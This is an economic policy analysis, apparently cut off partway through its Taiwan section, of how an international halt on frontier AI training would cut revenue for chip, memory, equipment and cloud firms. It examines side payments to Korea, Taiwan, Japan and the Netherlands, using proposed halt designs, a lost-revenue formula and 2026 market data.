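# Compensating coalition members for semiconductor and cloud revenue lost to an AI halt

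## What an AI halt is and who supplies the computing it would stop

An AI halt is an international agreement that stops the training of AI systems above a set scale or capability. Its advocates fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, before anybody knows how to control it. No government has signed such an agreement, but published designs exist. They work mainly through hardware, because a few firms in a few countries supply the specialised chips used to train the largest models.

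Those firms earn a great deal from the chips. A government that helps to enforce a halt is therefore asking its own exporters to give up sales, and it may reasonably want something in return. The rest of the coalition, the group of states behind the halt, could compensate it. Economists would call this a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that states give another state so that it joins an agreement or stays in it. Designers of halts have written little about side payments to chip-producing countries. How much that gap matters depends on what computing a halt would stop and who supplies it.

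### Training, inference and permitted AI

A large AI model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers until the model does its tasks well. Inference means running a trained model, which happens every time a chatbot gives an answer. Frontier training means training the most capable models, and it takes thousands of specialised chips or more.

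Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has since given way to faster chips, but policy papers still use it as a yardstick. It performs about 10^15 of these operations a second on the assumptions of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, who suppose low-precision arithmetic and chips that work at half their rated speed. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For N chips, the time it takes to reach that limit is

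seconds ≈ 10^24 / (N × 10^15).

Sixteen H100s would need two years of computing to break the ban. A thousand would need a little under twelve days, and 100,000 would need less than three hours. A small firm with a rack or two of chips would therefore take far longer to do this than the owner of a large data centre, so the designers of a halt focus on data centres and chip factories and can mostly ignore laptops.

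A halt still permits existing models and narrow or tool systems that developers build for specific tasks. Scher and colleagues give self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples of such systems, and they would let companies keep running their existing chatbots. But a chip that a company buys to run existing models (inference) can also train new ones, so somebody has to check how its owner uses it. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables in a data centre. Chipmakers would keep their inference customers if the checks work, but the coalition may have to switch off inference chips too if they fail.

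### One server, from design to data centre

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a mid-2025 price of about $30,000 for an H100 chip. At that price, the chips alone in a server with eight H100s cost about $240,000.

Nvidia, based in California, designs AI chips but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and they think only two or three of its plants support the process used to make most AI chips.

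TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon using light of very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines. It builds about forty a year and charges more than $200 million for each, according to *The Geography of Compute*, a Root Nodes newsletter article. Chipmakers also need machines that coat silicon wafers, deposit thin films on them and etch the films away, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is a leading supplier of those. Advantest, also Japanese, makes machines that test the chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also control trade in this equipment, because its definition of chip manufacturing equipment covers deposition, etching and testing as well as lithography.

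High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside each processor, in stacks of chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor fully used. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so the server has 640. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market. After the chips are packaged and tested, a company such as Dell or Supermicro assembles the server. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google then installs it in a data centre and rents out its computing power.

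Most of the data centres are in different countries from the chip factories. As of May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, while South Korea, which sells the memory chips, had no major publicly known cluster in operation. Other countries run most of the cloud business.

Money moves along this chain in the opposite direction to the goods. It enters as the cloud provider's capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and factories. Each supplier then passes part of what it receives to its own suppliers.

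### Why the host states have to take part

A narrow supply chain makes a halt easier to enforce. Scher and his co-authors' group, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. According to an estimate on the book's website, even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. China is trying to do so and already makes some notable AI chips, but the team describes its progress as slow.

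If the Netherlands stayed out of the coalition, ASML could sell lithography machines to buyers the coalition had refused. If Korea stayed out, buyers outside the coalition could get high-bandwidth memory there. This is a harder problem than ordinary free-riding, in which a state benefits from an agreement without sharing its burdens. Most treaties still work with some free-riders. A climate agreement that lacks a few small members still cuts emissions, and a halt could likewise work without a country that has no chips and no AI industry. It could not easily work without a major supplier, whose exports would help other states escape the restrictions.

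The team discusses free-riding at some length, mostly about states that might use AI chips. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside, which pay for compliance, and the companies inside would then lobby their governments to leave. Members would also have to pay to monitor non-members, which burdens small countries most. Both points are sound, but they don't quite describe the position of Taiwan or the Netherlands, where the main cost of membership might be the revenue lost when a national champion has to turn customers away.

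### Three designs

The three designs differ mainly in what happens to the chips.

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Further training of a model that predates the agreement may not exceed 10^23. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the 10^24 limit, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. The agreement lets owners keep their chips in facilities open to inspectors, and lets factories go on making new ones under supervision.

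Some of the draft's less prominent terms matter a good deal to suppliers. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, may cap annual world production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacement and "modest expansion". Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, need the consent of the whole Council. ASML could not ship a machine to Taiwan unless both Washington and Beijing agreed. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways to make them, which Nvidia, TSMC and the equipment makers all depend on for their next generation of products. A member that withdraws must first give up or disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, which leaves a country whose economy depends on its foundries with almost no practical way to withdraw.

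Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would "impose costs on industry and financial markets", but they do not estimate those costs. They suggest attracting other countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and holding economic sanctions in reserve. The draft also offers chipmaking states an inducement, which is permission to continue their existing business. A member may make and own AI chips without facing a "protective response" from the others, which can extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

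The draft has no clause compensating states, chipmakers or equipment makers for lost sales. It uses the word "compensation" only in connection with people who own chips. It includes a note that, under the American constitution, a government must pay for private property it seizes, and an appendix suggests that governments buy chips from their owners or offer subsidised electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings. Members of the Executive Council fund the coalition's regular budget, and the article that creates that budget does not provide for payments to other members.

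This is odd, because the paper acknowledges that countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. The MIRI team goes further in its separate post on countries outside the agreement. It wants membership to be economically worthwhile, with technical assistance and cost-sharing for lower-income countries. But Taiwan, Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are all rich, so they would not receive that help. Access to the coalition's computing is also less attractive to the countries that build the hardware than to those that have none.

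In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters, published a second design, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and says it is not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that each side may audit. Companies keep training models there under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most gifted humans.

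Plan A is a halt only in the sense that it forbids anything above the ceiling. Its authors call it a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Computing capacity keeps growing throughout, and so does nearly everything else. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to the scenario, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year. On those assumptions, chipmakers might sell far more than they do today, and any loss would be only relative to an even faster boom. The group has also sketched an indefinite halt called Plan S, according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. That would presumably leave suppliers much worse off.

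The same blogger guesses in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that rules of this kind would move chipmaking from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for annoyingness. He also guesses that they would raise prices, but by an amount that the general trend would soon outweigh. He is sympathetic to such rules, and his guess concerns the burden of regulation more than lost orders.

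Other countries join Plan A as observers with little real vote. In exchange for following the rules, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, arguing that no other country can do much with AI. It describes the places outside the United States and China that host the chip companies and factories as "client states kept on very short leashes". The post is not an official statement of the plan, but the remark exposes an assumption that a Dutch or Korean minister might dispute. Neither the post nor the group's own announcement mentions payment for lost chip sales. This omission is only weak evidence about the whole plan, because both are short compared with the full scenario, which has 90 pages and more than a dozen supplements.

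David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up the British government's institute on AI risk, proposes that governments get rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026), he calls for doing this under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. He names TSMC, ASML and Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's lenses, and thinks agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring the others along. Merion West's profile of him, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports his view that no method of ending the race is sturdier than stopping the manufacture of advanced AI chips.

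Some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, as Scher and colleagues point out. A country that dismantled its most advanced factories could therefore lose ordinary business along with its AI orders. Krueger argues that consumers would mainly give up AI, since phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. He may be right about consumers, but his argument leaves out the losses to producers.

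Still, he comes closest to proposing compensation for the industry. He suggests government "buyouts" to compensate the companies involved and "buybacks", perhaps at a large mark-up, for people who hand in chips that the authorities have not traced. He gives no amount and does not say which government would pay. He also offers nothing to a state, which would lose exports, wages and tax revenue even if TSMC's shareholders received full compensation.

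The designs differ because a halt that removes more hardware depends less on inspectors but takes more income from the countries whose cooperation it needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a world full of AI chips gives a cheating government a short path to superintelligence, whereas a country that had to rebuild a dismantled supply chain might need a decade or more. Their design nonetheless keeps the chips for the benefits they bring and relies on inspection. In principle, a side payment could ease this tradeoff, because suppliers might then accept a stricter design than they otherwise would.

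### The political position in autumn 2026

No government is publicly negotiating on any of these terms. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and although the debate has shifted since then, that will is still missing. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Amodei's proposal is much milder than a halt, but his company trains frontier models and would bear some of the cost.

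President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails within days. In remarks that Axios reported on 14 September, he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His government has been more willing to talk to China. On 25 September it announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

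## How a halt turns into lost orders for chips, equipment and cloud services

A halt affects AI companies first, and a memory factory in Korea loses orders only after several other firms have changed their plans. Each of those firms has contracts, spare capacity and other customers, so the loss grows or shrinks as it passes from one firm to the next.

### From a banned training run to a cancelled order

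Anthropic is a good example because it had to disclose much of its computing spending when it filed for a public share sale in October 2026. It owns very little hardware and rents from cloud providers. If a halt forbade its next training run, it would need less computing but couldn't simply cancel its contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes the exit terms. Anthropic can leave its deals with Amazon and Microsoft only if the provider breaks the contract or fails to deliver. Either side can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice once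 the initial periods end in early 2027. At full delivery, that deal costs Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month.

A cloud provider with a firm contract would therefore keep collecting rent for idle chips. It would have little reason to buy more, so chip designers could lose orders before the provider lost any rent. Nvidia would then order fewer processors from TSMC and less high-bandwidth memory. But SK Hynix has long-term agreements with about ten key customers, according to IBTimes Australia's *SK Hynix ADRs Fall More Than 6% as Memory Rally Breaks*, so memory orders might hold up for a while too. Eventually TSMC and SK Hynix would postpone new production lines, and ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose orders for the machines for those lines.

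Contracts delay these losses but may not prevent them. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic can sign such deals only because it expects to grow very quickly. If a halt ended that expectation, the company might have to renegotiate or default, and lawyers would argue over whether a government ban excuses a customer from paying. If the provider hasn't built the capacity yet, both sides might prefer to cancel, since the provider gains little by buying chips for a customer who can't pay.

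The voluntary pauses of 2026 are poor evidence of how a halt would affect orders. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Yet the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, more than in the first half of the year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company that expects to resume training keeps its chips, and Anthropic also had paying customers waiting for them. An indefinite halt would remove the expectation of resuming.

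### How much computing goes to training

The size of the loss depends largely on how much computing AI companies use for training and research, and estimates vary by company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after R&D took more the year before. OpenAI's accounts are broadly consistent with this. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, by Jacobs, reports R&D spending of $19.18 billion in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. That ratio overstates training because R&D includes researchers' pay. But $10.59 billion of the R&D money went to Microsoft, probably mostly for computing, and that amount is about 59 percent of the total when combined with the cost of revenue.

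Anthropic devotes more to R&D. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, up to 44 percent went to serving customers. Internal use includes Anthropic's staff using its model Claude for their own work, which most halts would allow because it is inference.

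OpenAI apparently expected training to take about two-thirds of its computing spending. In February 2026 it forecast that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models in the years to 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Such long-range plans change quickly. The company gave investors a computing total of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in a July presentation, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

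Not all of this R&D would count as training under a treaty. The last, large run that produces a finished model costs much less than the experiments that lead up to it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing costs in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The estimates have wide error bars, but all three are low. A halt that stopped only final runs would at first affect a small part of the R&D budget. Spending on experiments would probably fall later, since a company has less reason to pay for them if it can never use the results at scale. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also cover many experiments directly. An experiment one-hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run would use about 3 × 10^22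 operations, which is above the level at which the draft requires approval.

However, chipmakers also sell to many customers besides the leading AI companies. The five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements, or serves smaller developers and open models. If the five use 45 percent and devote 60 percent of that to R&D, frontier R&D takes about 27 percent of the world's AI computing. That share is likely to rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the world as a whole.

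Nvidia told visitors to its 2026 developer conference that inference, rather than training, now defines AI. It gave no percentages, and as a seller it has an interest in demand that a training ban would not affect. Still, its claim is compatible with Anthropic's accounts, because many of Nvidia's customers do not train large models.

### A formula for lost revenue

A simple formula brings these quantities together:

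lost revenue = R × a × (t × d + (1 − t) × e)

R is a firm's revenue, and a is the share of it that comes from AI. A share t of the AI chips that customers buy is for training and research, and the halt stops a fraction d of those purchases. The remaining share, 1 − t, is for inference, and those purchases fall by a fraction e. Both d and e are relative to what customers would have bought without the halt.

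Take a supplier with revenue of 100 that earns 60 percent of it from AI. Suppose half of AI chip purchases are for training and research, a halt stops nine-tenths of them, and purchases for inference fall by a fifth. Then the loss is

100 × 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 60 × 0.55 = 33.

The supplier loses a third of its revenue, about four-fifths of it from training and the rest from inference. With the other values unchanged, the loss is 22.5% of revenue at a training share of 0.25, which is close to the figure for the world market, and about 41% at a share of 0.7, which is closer to Anthropic's. The loss also depends on what the halt forbids. If it stopped only final training runs (d = 0.2), the loss at a training share of 0.5 would be 12%.

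The three halt designs imply quite different values for d and e. The table keeps a at 0.6 and t at 0.5. None of the designs specifies such values, so these are illustrative.

| Halt design | d | e | Loss out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, chip production uncapped | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33 |
| Draft agreement, chip production capped | 0.9 | 0.35 | 37.5 |
| Plan A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Krueger's dismantling of the supply chain | 1 | 1 | 60 |

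The second row reflects the power of the draft's Executive Council to limit world chip production to replacement and modest expansion. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, which would make that year's sales two-thirds of the year-end stock. If owners then replaced a fifth of their chips each year and the Council allowed another 5 percent for expansion, chipmakers' annual sales could equal only a quarter of that stock, or 62.5 percent less than in 2025.

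Under Plan A, training continues below a rising ceiling and a booming economy buys more inference, so the added demand for inference can offset the lost demand for training. Krueger's proposal eliminates AI chip sales. The supplier could also lose part of the other 40, its non-AI business. If a third of that business depended on the dismantled factories, the total loss would rise from 60 to about 73.

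The formula also shows how much extra inference demand would fully offset a supplier's loss. The loss is zero when e = −t × d / (1 − t). If half of purchases go to training and d is 0.9, customers would have to buy 90 percent more chips for inference than they would have without the halt. If a quarter go to training, the figure falls to 30 percent. Whether suppliers need compensation at all could therefore depend on the training share, which nobody knows very well.

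The formula leaves out price. SK Hynix reported an operating profit of 76 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia, and a memory maker earns such a margin only in a severe shortage. A halt could end the shortage. If the supplier in the example lost 33 percent of its sales and prices for the rest fell by 20 percent, its revenue would drop by about 46 percent instead of 33 percent.

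### Why inference purchases could fall or rise

Purchases for inference could fall, most directly because chips freed from training can do the work instead. According to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so many of its chips can presumably move from training to inference. Inspectors might first insist on slower connections between those chips.

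The effect depends on how fast the market is growing. If half of a fleet of 100 chips is used for training and research, a halt idles 45. If owners had planned to triple the fleet within a year, they would have bought 100 more chips for inference. The idle chips replace 45 of those, so e is 0.45. If only a quarter of the fleet is used for training, fewer than 23 chips go idle while planned inference purchases are 150, and e drops to 0.15. But in a market growing by 20 percent a year, the 45 idle chips would cover more than three years' growth in inference. The effect is temporary in every case, because customers eventually absorb the spare chips or the chips wear out.

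A halt could also reduce chip orders by discouraging investors. Jacobs reports that OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million pay. The company was on track to consume $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Some of the investors supplying that cash are presumably betting on models that do not exist yet. If a halt ruled those models out, OpenAI might lose some of this funding and have to restrict free use. It would then need fewer chips for inference as well as for training.

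There are also good reasons to expect more inference. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic has said that demand exceeds the computing available to it. Such a company would gladly use idle chips to serve paying customers, and it could use some of its former training budget to cut prices. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

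However, that demand grew while the models were improving. Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear whether they would have done so if Claude had stayed the same. Some of the growth came from people finding new uses for existing models. A halt would not stop that, but it would stop the regular release of better models.

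Demand also has to grow quickly just to keep chip orders level, because each chip now does more of the work of running agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By December 2026, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. A halt that began in a glut would hurt inference purchases more than one that began during the summer's shortage. I would not rely on any single value of e, and 0.2 is best read as a mid-range guess.

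### Why equipment makers lose proportionally more

A chipmaker buys machines to replace old ones and to expand. When it stops growing, only the replacement orders continue. Suppose a chipmaker with 100 machines replaces 5 percent of them each year and expands by 20 percent. It orders 25 machines a year. If it stops expanding, its orders fall to 5, a drop of 80 percent, even though its output stays level. Orders also fall if growth only slows. If the chipmaker expands by 10 percent instead of 20, it sells more chips than the year before but orders only 15 machines, a drop of 40 percent.

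If output falls, the chipmaker may not even need to replace machines that wear out. Suppose it loses a third of its sales for good and has no other use for the capacity. If 5 percent of the original machines wear out each year, it could go more than six years without buying another. This is an extreme case, since memory makers and foundries can move some capacity to ordinary products, and equipment makers also earn money from service and spare parts. Even so, ASML could lose most of its AI-related orders in a halt that left TSMC's factories busy.

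Who bears the loss also depends on when the halt comes. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories, and analysts expect substantial new capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Yang, Hunter and Chauhan, 2026, *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq listing on weak earnings outlook*). If a halt came before the companies ordered the machines, the equipment makers would bear much of the loss. If it came afterwards, the equipment makers would already have their money, and the Korean companies would own factories with too few customers.

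The same logic applies one step down the chain, where Nvidia is the equipment maker and the cloud provider is its customer. Most of Nvidia's sales go into expanding fleets of chips, while a cloud provider earns rent on its whole fleet, including old chips. The cloud provider's AI revenue therefore tends to fall later than Nvidia's and by a smaller fraction, provided that its tenants can still pay.

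### What share prices can show

Share prices offer a rough check on this, because investors try to price in future losses before companies report them. On Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, SK Hynix fell 6.35 percent in Seoul, though it had issued no earnings warning. Samsung fell 4.05 percent, and Korea's main index, the KOSPI, fell 3.26 percent. An analyst at Daishin Securities called the controversy over the pace of AI the main factor, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks dip over 3% on Mideast uncertainties, AI warnings* (2026).

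Other news may also have moved share prices that day. Oil stood above $108 a barrel after talks on reopening the Strait of Hormuz were postponed, and Lee (2026), in *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns*, also cites high interest rates. Bank shares rose, which is consistent with investors expecting rates to stay high. Subtracting the wider market's movement is a simple way to remove such influences. Subtracting the KOSPI's fall leaves SK Hynix down 3.1 percent, but this removes too much, because SK Hynix and Samsung make up a large part of the KOSPI. Japan's Nikkei index fell only 0.81 percent, according to TMTPost's *韩国KOSPI指数收跌超3%，SK海力士跌超6%*, and subtracting that fall instead leaves SK Hynix down 5.5 percent.

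Even a clean figure would not show how large a loss investors expected. Suppose they thought a halt would permanently cut SK Hynix's revenue by 33 percent. At the company's second-quarter margin, its operating profit would fall by about 43 percent if its costs stayed the same. If the share price moved in line with profit, a fall of 3.1 to 5.5 percent would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a halt by roughly 7 to 13 percentage points. But the shares would also fall that much if investors had become nearly certain of a slight slowdown.

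The second episode is weaker evidence. On 28 September, after news that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, SK Hynix fell about 4.8 percent, Samsung 4.6 percent, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia 2.3 percent, and TSMC 1 percent. The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks sink over 2.5% on chip losses* (2026) attributes the fall in Seoul to investors taking profits after four days of gains. The Korean companies fell most, which fits that explanation fairly well, since a serious fear of a halt should have hit TSMC hard too. However, TSMC's shares trade in both Taipei and New York, so its figure may reflect different trading hours and news.

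Much larger falls occurred in 2026 without any news of a halt.

| Date in 2026 | Explanation in the press | SK Hynix | Samsung | KOSPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Profit-taking after a New York listing, worries about earnings | over 15% | nearly 11% | about 9% |
| 28 July (day's low) | Financing of AI construction, Chinese competition | 11.1% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 14 September | Debate on the pace of AI, oil, interest rates | 6.35% | 4.05% | 3.26% |
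| 28 September | Profit-taking, OpenAI's pause | about 4.8% | about 4.6% | over 2.5% |
| 12–13 October | Bond yields and the cost of capital | 8% | 10% | over 6% |
| 6 November (early trading) | Delays to AI data centres | 11.7% | 10% | at least 8% |

Chip stocks fell in July after reports that Chinese firms were developing their own lithography machines, according to The Standard's *Korean chip stocks tumble with SK Hynix below US listing price* (2026). Investors also worried that cheap Chinese models might need fewer advanced chips. A Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, *'Brutal session' for chip stocks shows AI trade is turning*, attributed October's fall to rising and volatile bond yields, which make borrowing for data centres more expensive. One fund manager it quoted saw no fundamental deterioration in demand for AI.

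Korean chip share prices also swing too far on news of every kind. Many investors hold the shares through funds that use borrowed money to double each day's gain or loss, as Yang and colleagues describe. Patria.cz's *Nejhorší den na burze* reports that the Korean exchange had halted trading seven times in 2026 by mid-July, and that there had been only 13 such halts since 2000. A fall of 5 or 6 percent is therefore not remarkable in this market.

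The November falls may be the most relevant to a halt, although nobody had proposed one. *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread* (Choi, 2026) reports that the KOSPI lost 5.28 percent on 5 November, amid concern that Democratic gains in the American midterm elections would bring tighter regulation of data centres. That night the main American index of chip shares fell 12.25 percent on fears of delays in building data centres. A limit on data centres threatens chip orders directly, whereas a pause in training leaves companies free to use the same chips for inference. The difference in the size of the falls is consistent with that, but two days of trading after an election are not a controlled test.

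SK Hynix lost about 34 percent of its value between the close on 14 September and early trading on 6 November, though no halt took place. If a coalition had begun a halt on 14 September and measured the damage by share prices, it would have compensated Korea for losses caused by rising bond yields and an American election.

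## How the losses would fall on Korea, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and cloud providers

Company accounts and trade statistics are a steadier guide to exposure than share prices. In 2026 they show a boom limited to a few countries. In July the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand as the top exporters of AI hardware. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that their first-quarter growth beat the fund's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short.

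The buyers are concentrated too. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, as Kurtenbach reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). They would also have to lead any halt, and if they stopped buying, other buyers could not come close to replacing them.

### Korea

SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating profit a year earlier was 11.4 trillion. Samsung's chip division made a profit of 106.5 trillion won, nearly all of the group's total, on revenue of 147.1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Together they earned about 190 trillion won, or more than $140 billion, in the quarter.

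A coalition that counted only lost sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would miss a large part of Korea's loss. SK Hynix has almost half of the world HBM market, according to Nomura figures in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), and says that demand is twice what it can supply. But in its own results, the company attributes much of the quarter's growth to ordinary server memory. Both products are made in the same factories, so when memory makers shift capacity to HBM, ordinary memory becomes scarce and its price rises. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, according to 박's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026).

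Chips brought in $62.98 billion of Korea's $121.64 billion in exports in November, or 51.8 percent. At that pace, chip exports would total about $756 billion a year, roughly a third of the country's GDP. China bought $30.6 billion of Korea's total exports that month and the United States bought $26.2 billion, according to EFE's *Exportaciones surcoreanas logran 121.640 millones de dólares en noviembre debido a chips* (2026). Together, these two likely leaders of a coalition bought nearly half of Korea's exports.

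Korea's GDP growth understates its boom. GDP was 3.8 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but gross domestic income rose much faster, by 13.2 percent in the first three months and by 15.7 percent in the next three, according to The Korea Times' *Korea likely to continue solid growth driven by robust chip exports* (2026). Real GDP measures output at constant prices, while the income measure also counts what a country gains when its export prices rise relative to its import prices. Korea is producing somewhat more than before and earning far more for it, so a fall in chip prices would hurt its income much more than its GDP.

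Households have seen only some of this money so far. Private consumption grew 2.6 percent in the first half, and Korea's central bank expects the boom to reach families mainly through bonuses, dividends, government transfers and a stronger currency, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's chip boom poised to lift consumer spending next year*. Corporate tax would help to pay for those transfers. A 25 percent tax on the two chip businesses' third-quarter profit would raise about 47 trillion won, before any deductions for investment. Companies settle much of their tax bill the following year, so after a halt, tax revenue would fall later than profits. Savers would lose money at once, because the two companies make up so much of the Korean stock index.

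Supply contracts would slow the losses. SK Hynix has long-term agreements, typically for five years, with 14 major customers. These cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and wants long-term contracts to cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity by 2030, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). It is less clear whether these contracts fix prices as well as quantities. SK Hynix says the structure of its agreements "reflects market conditions", which suggests that some prices can move.

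SK Hynix's losses would depend heavily on whether its contract prices held. If memory prices halved but half of the company's output kept its contract price, with volumes and costs unchanged, quarterly operating profit would fall from 83 trillion won to about 57 trillion. If the contract prices halved too, it would fall to about 31 trillion, which is still nearly three times what the company earned a year earlier. A Korean negotiator would call that a loss of more than 60 percent, but an American negotiator could reply that SK Hynix was still having one of the best years in its history.

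Other buyers could take much of the memory, but only at lower prices. Makers of phones and personal computers have been short of it, and Samsung's mobile division lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter as memory costs rose. Cheaper memory would help that division, offsetting a little of the memory revenue Samsung would lose in a halt.

### Taiwan

TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion in the third quarter, 68 percent of it from high-performance computing and 21 percent from smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing is broader than AI because it also includes processors for ordinary computers and servers. At the third-quarter rate, high-performance computing would bring TSMC about $127 billion a year, or about 12 percent of Taiwan's GDP.

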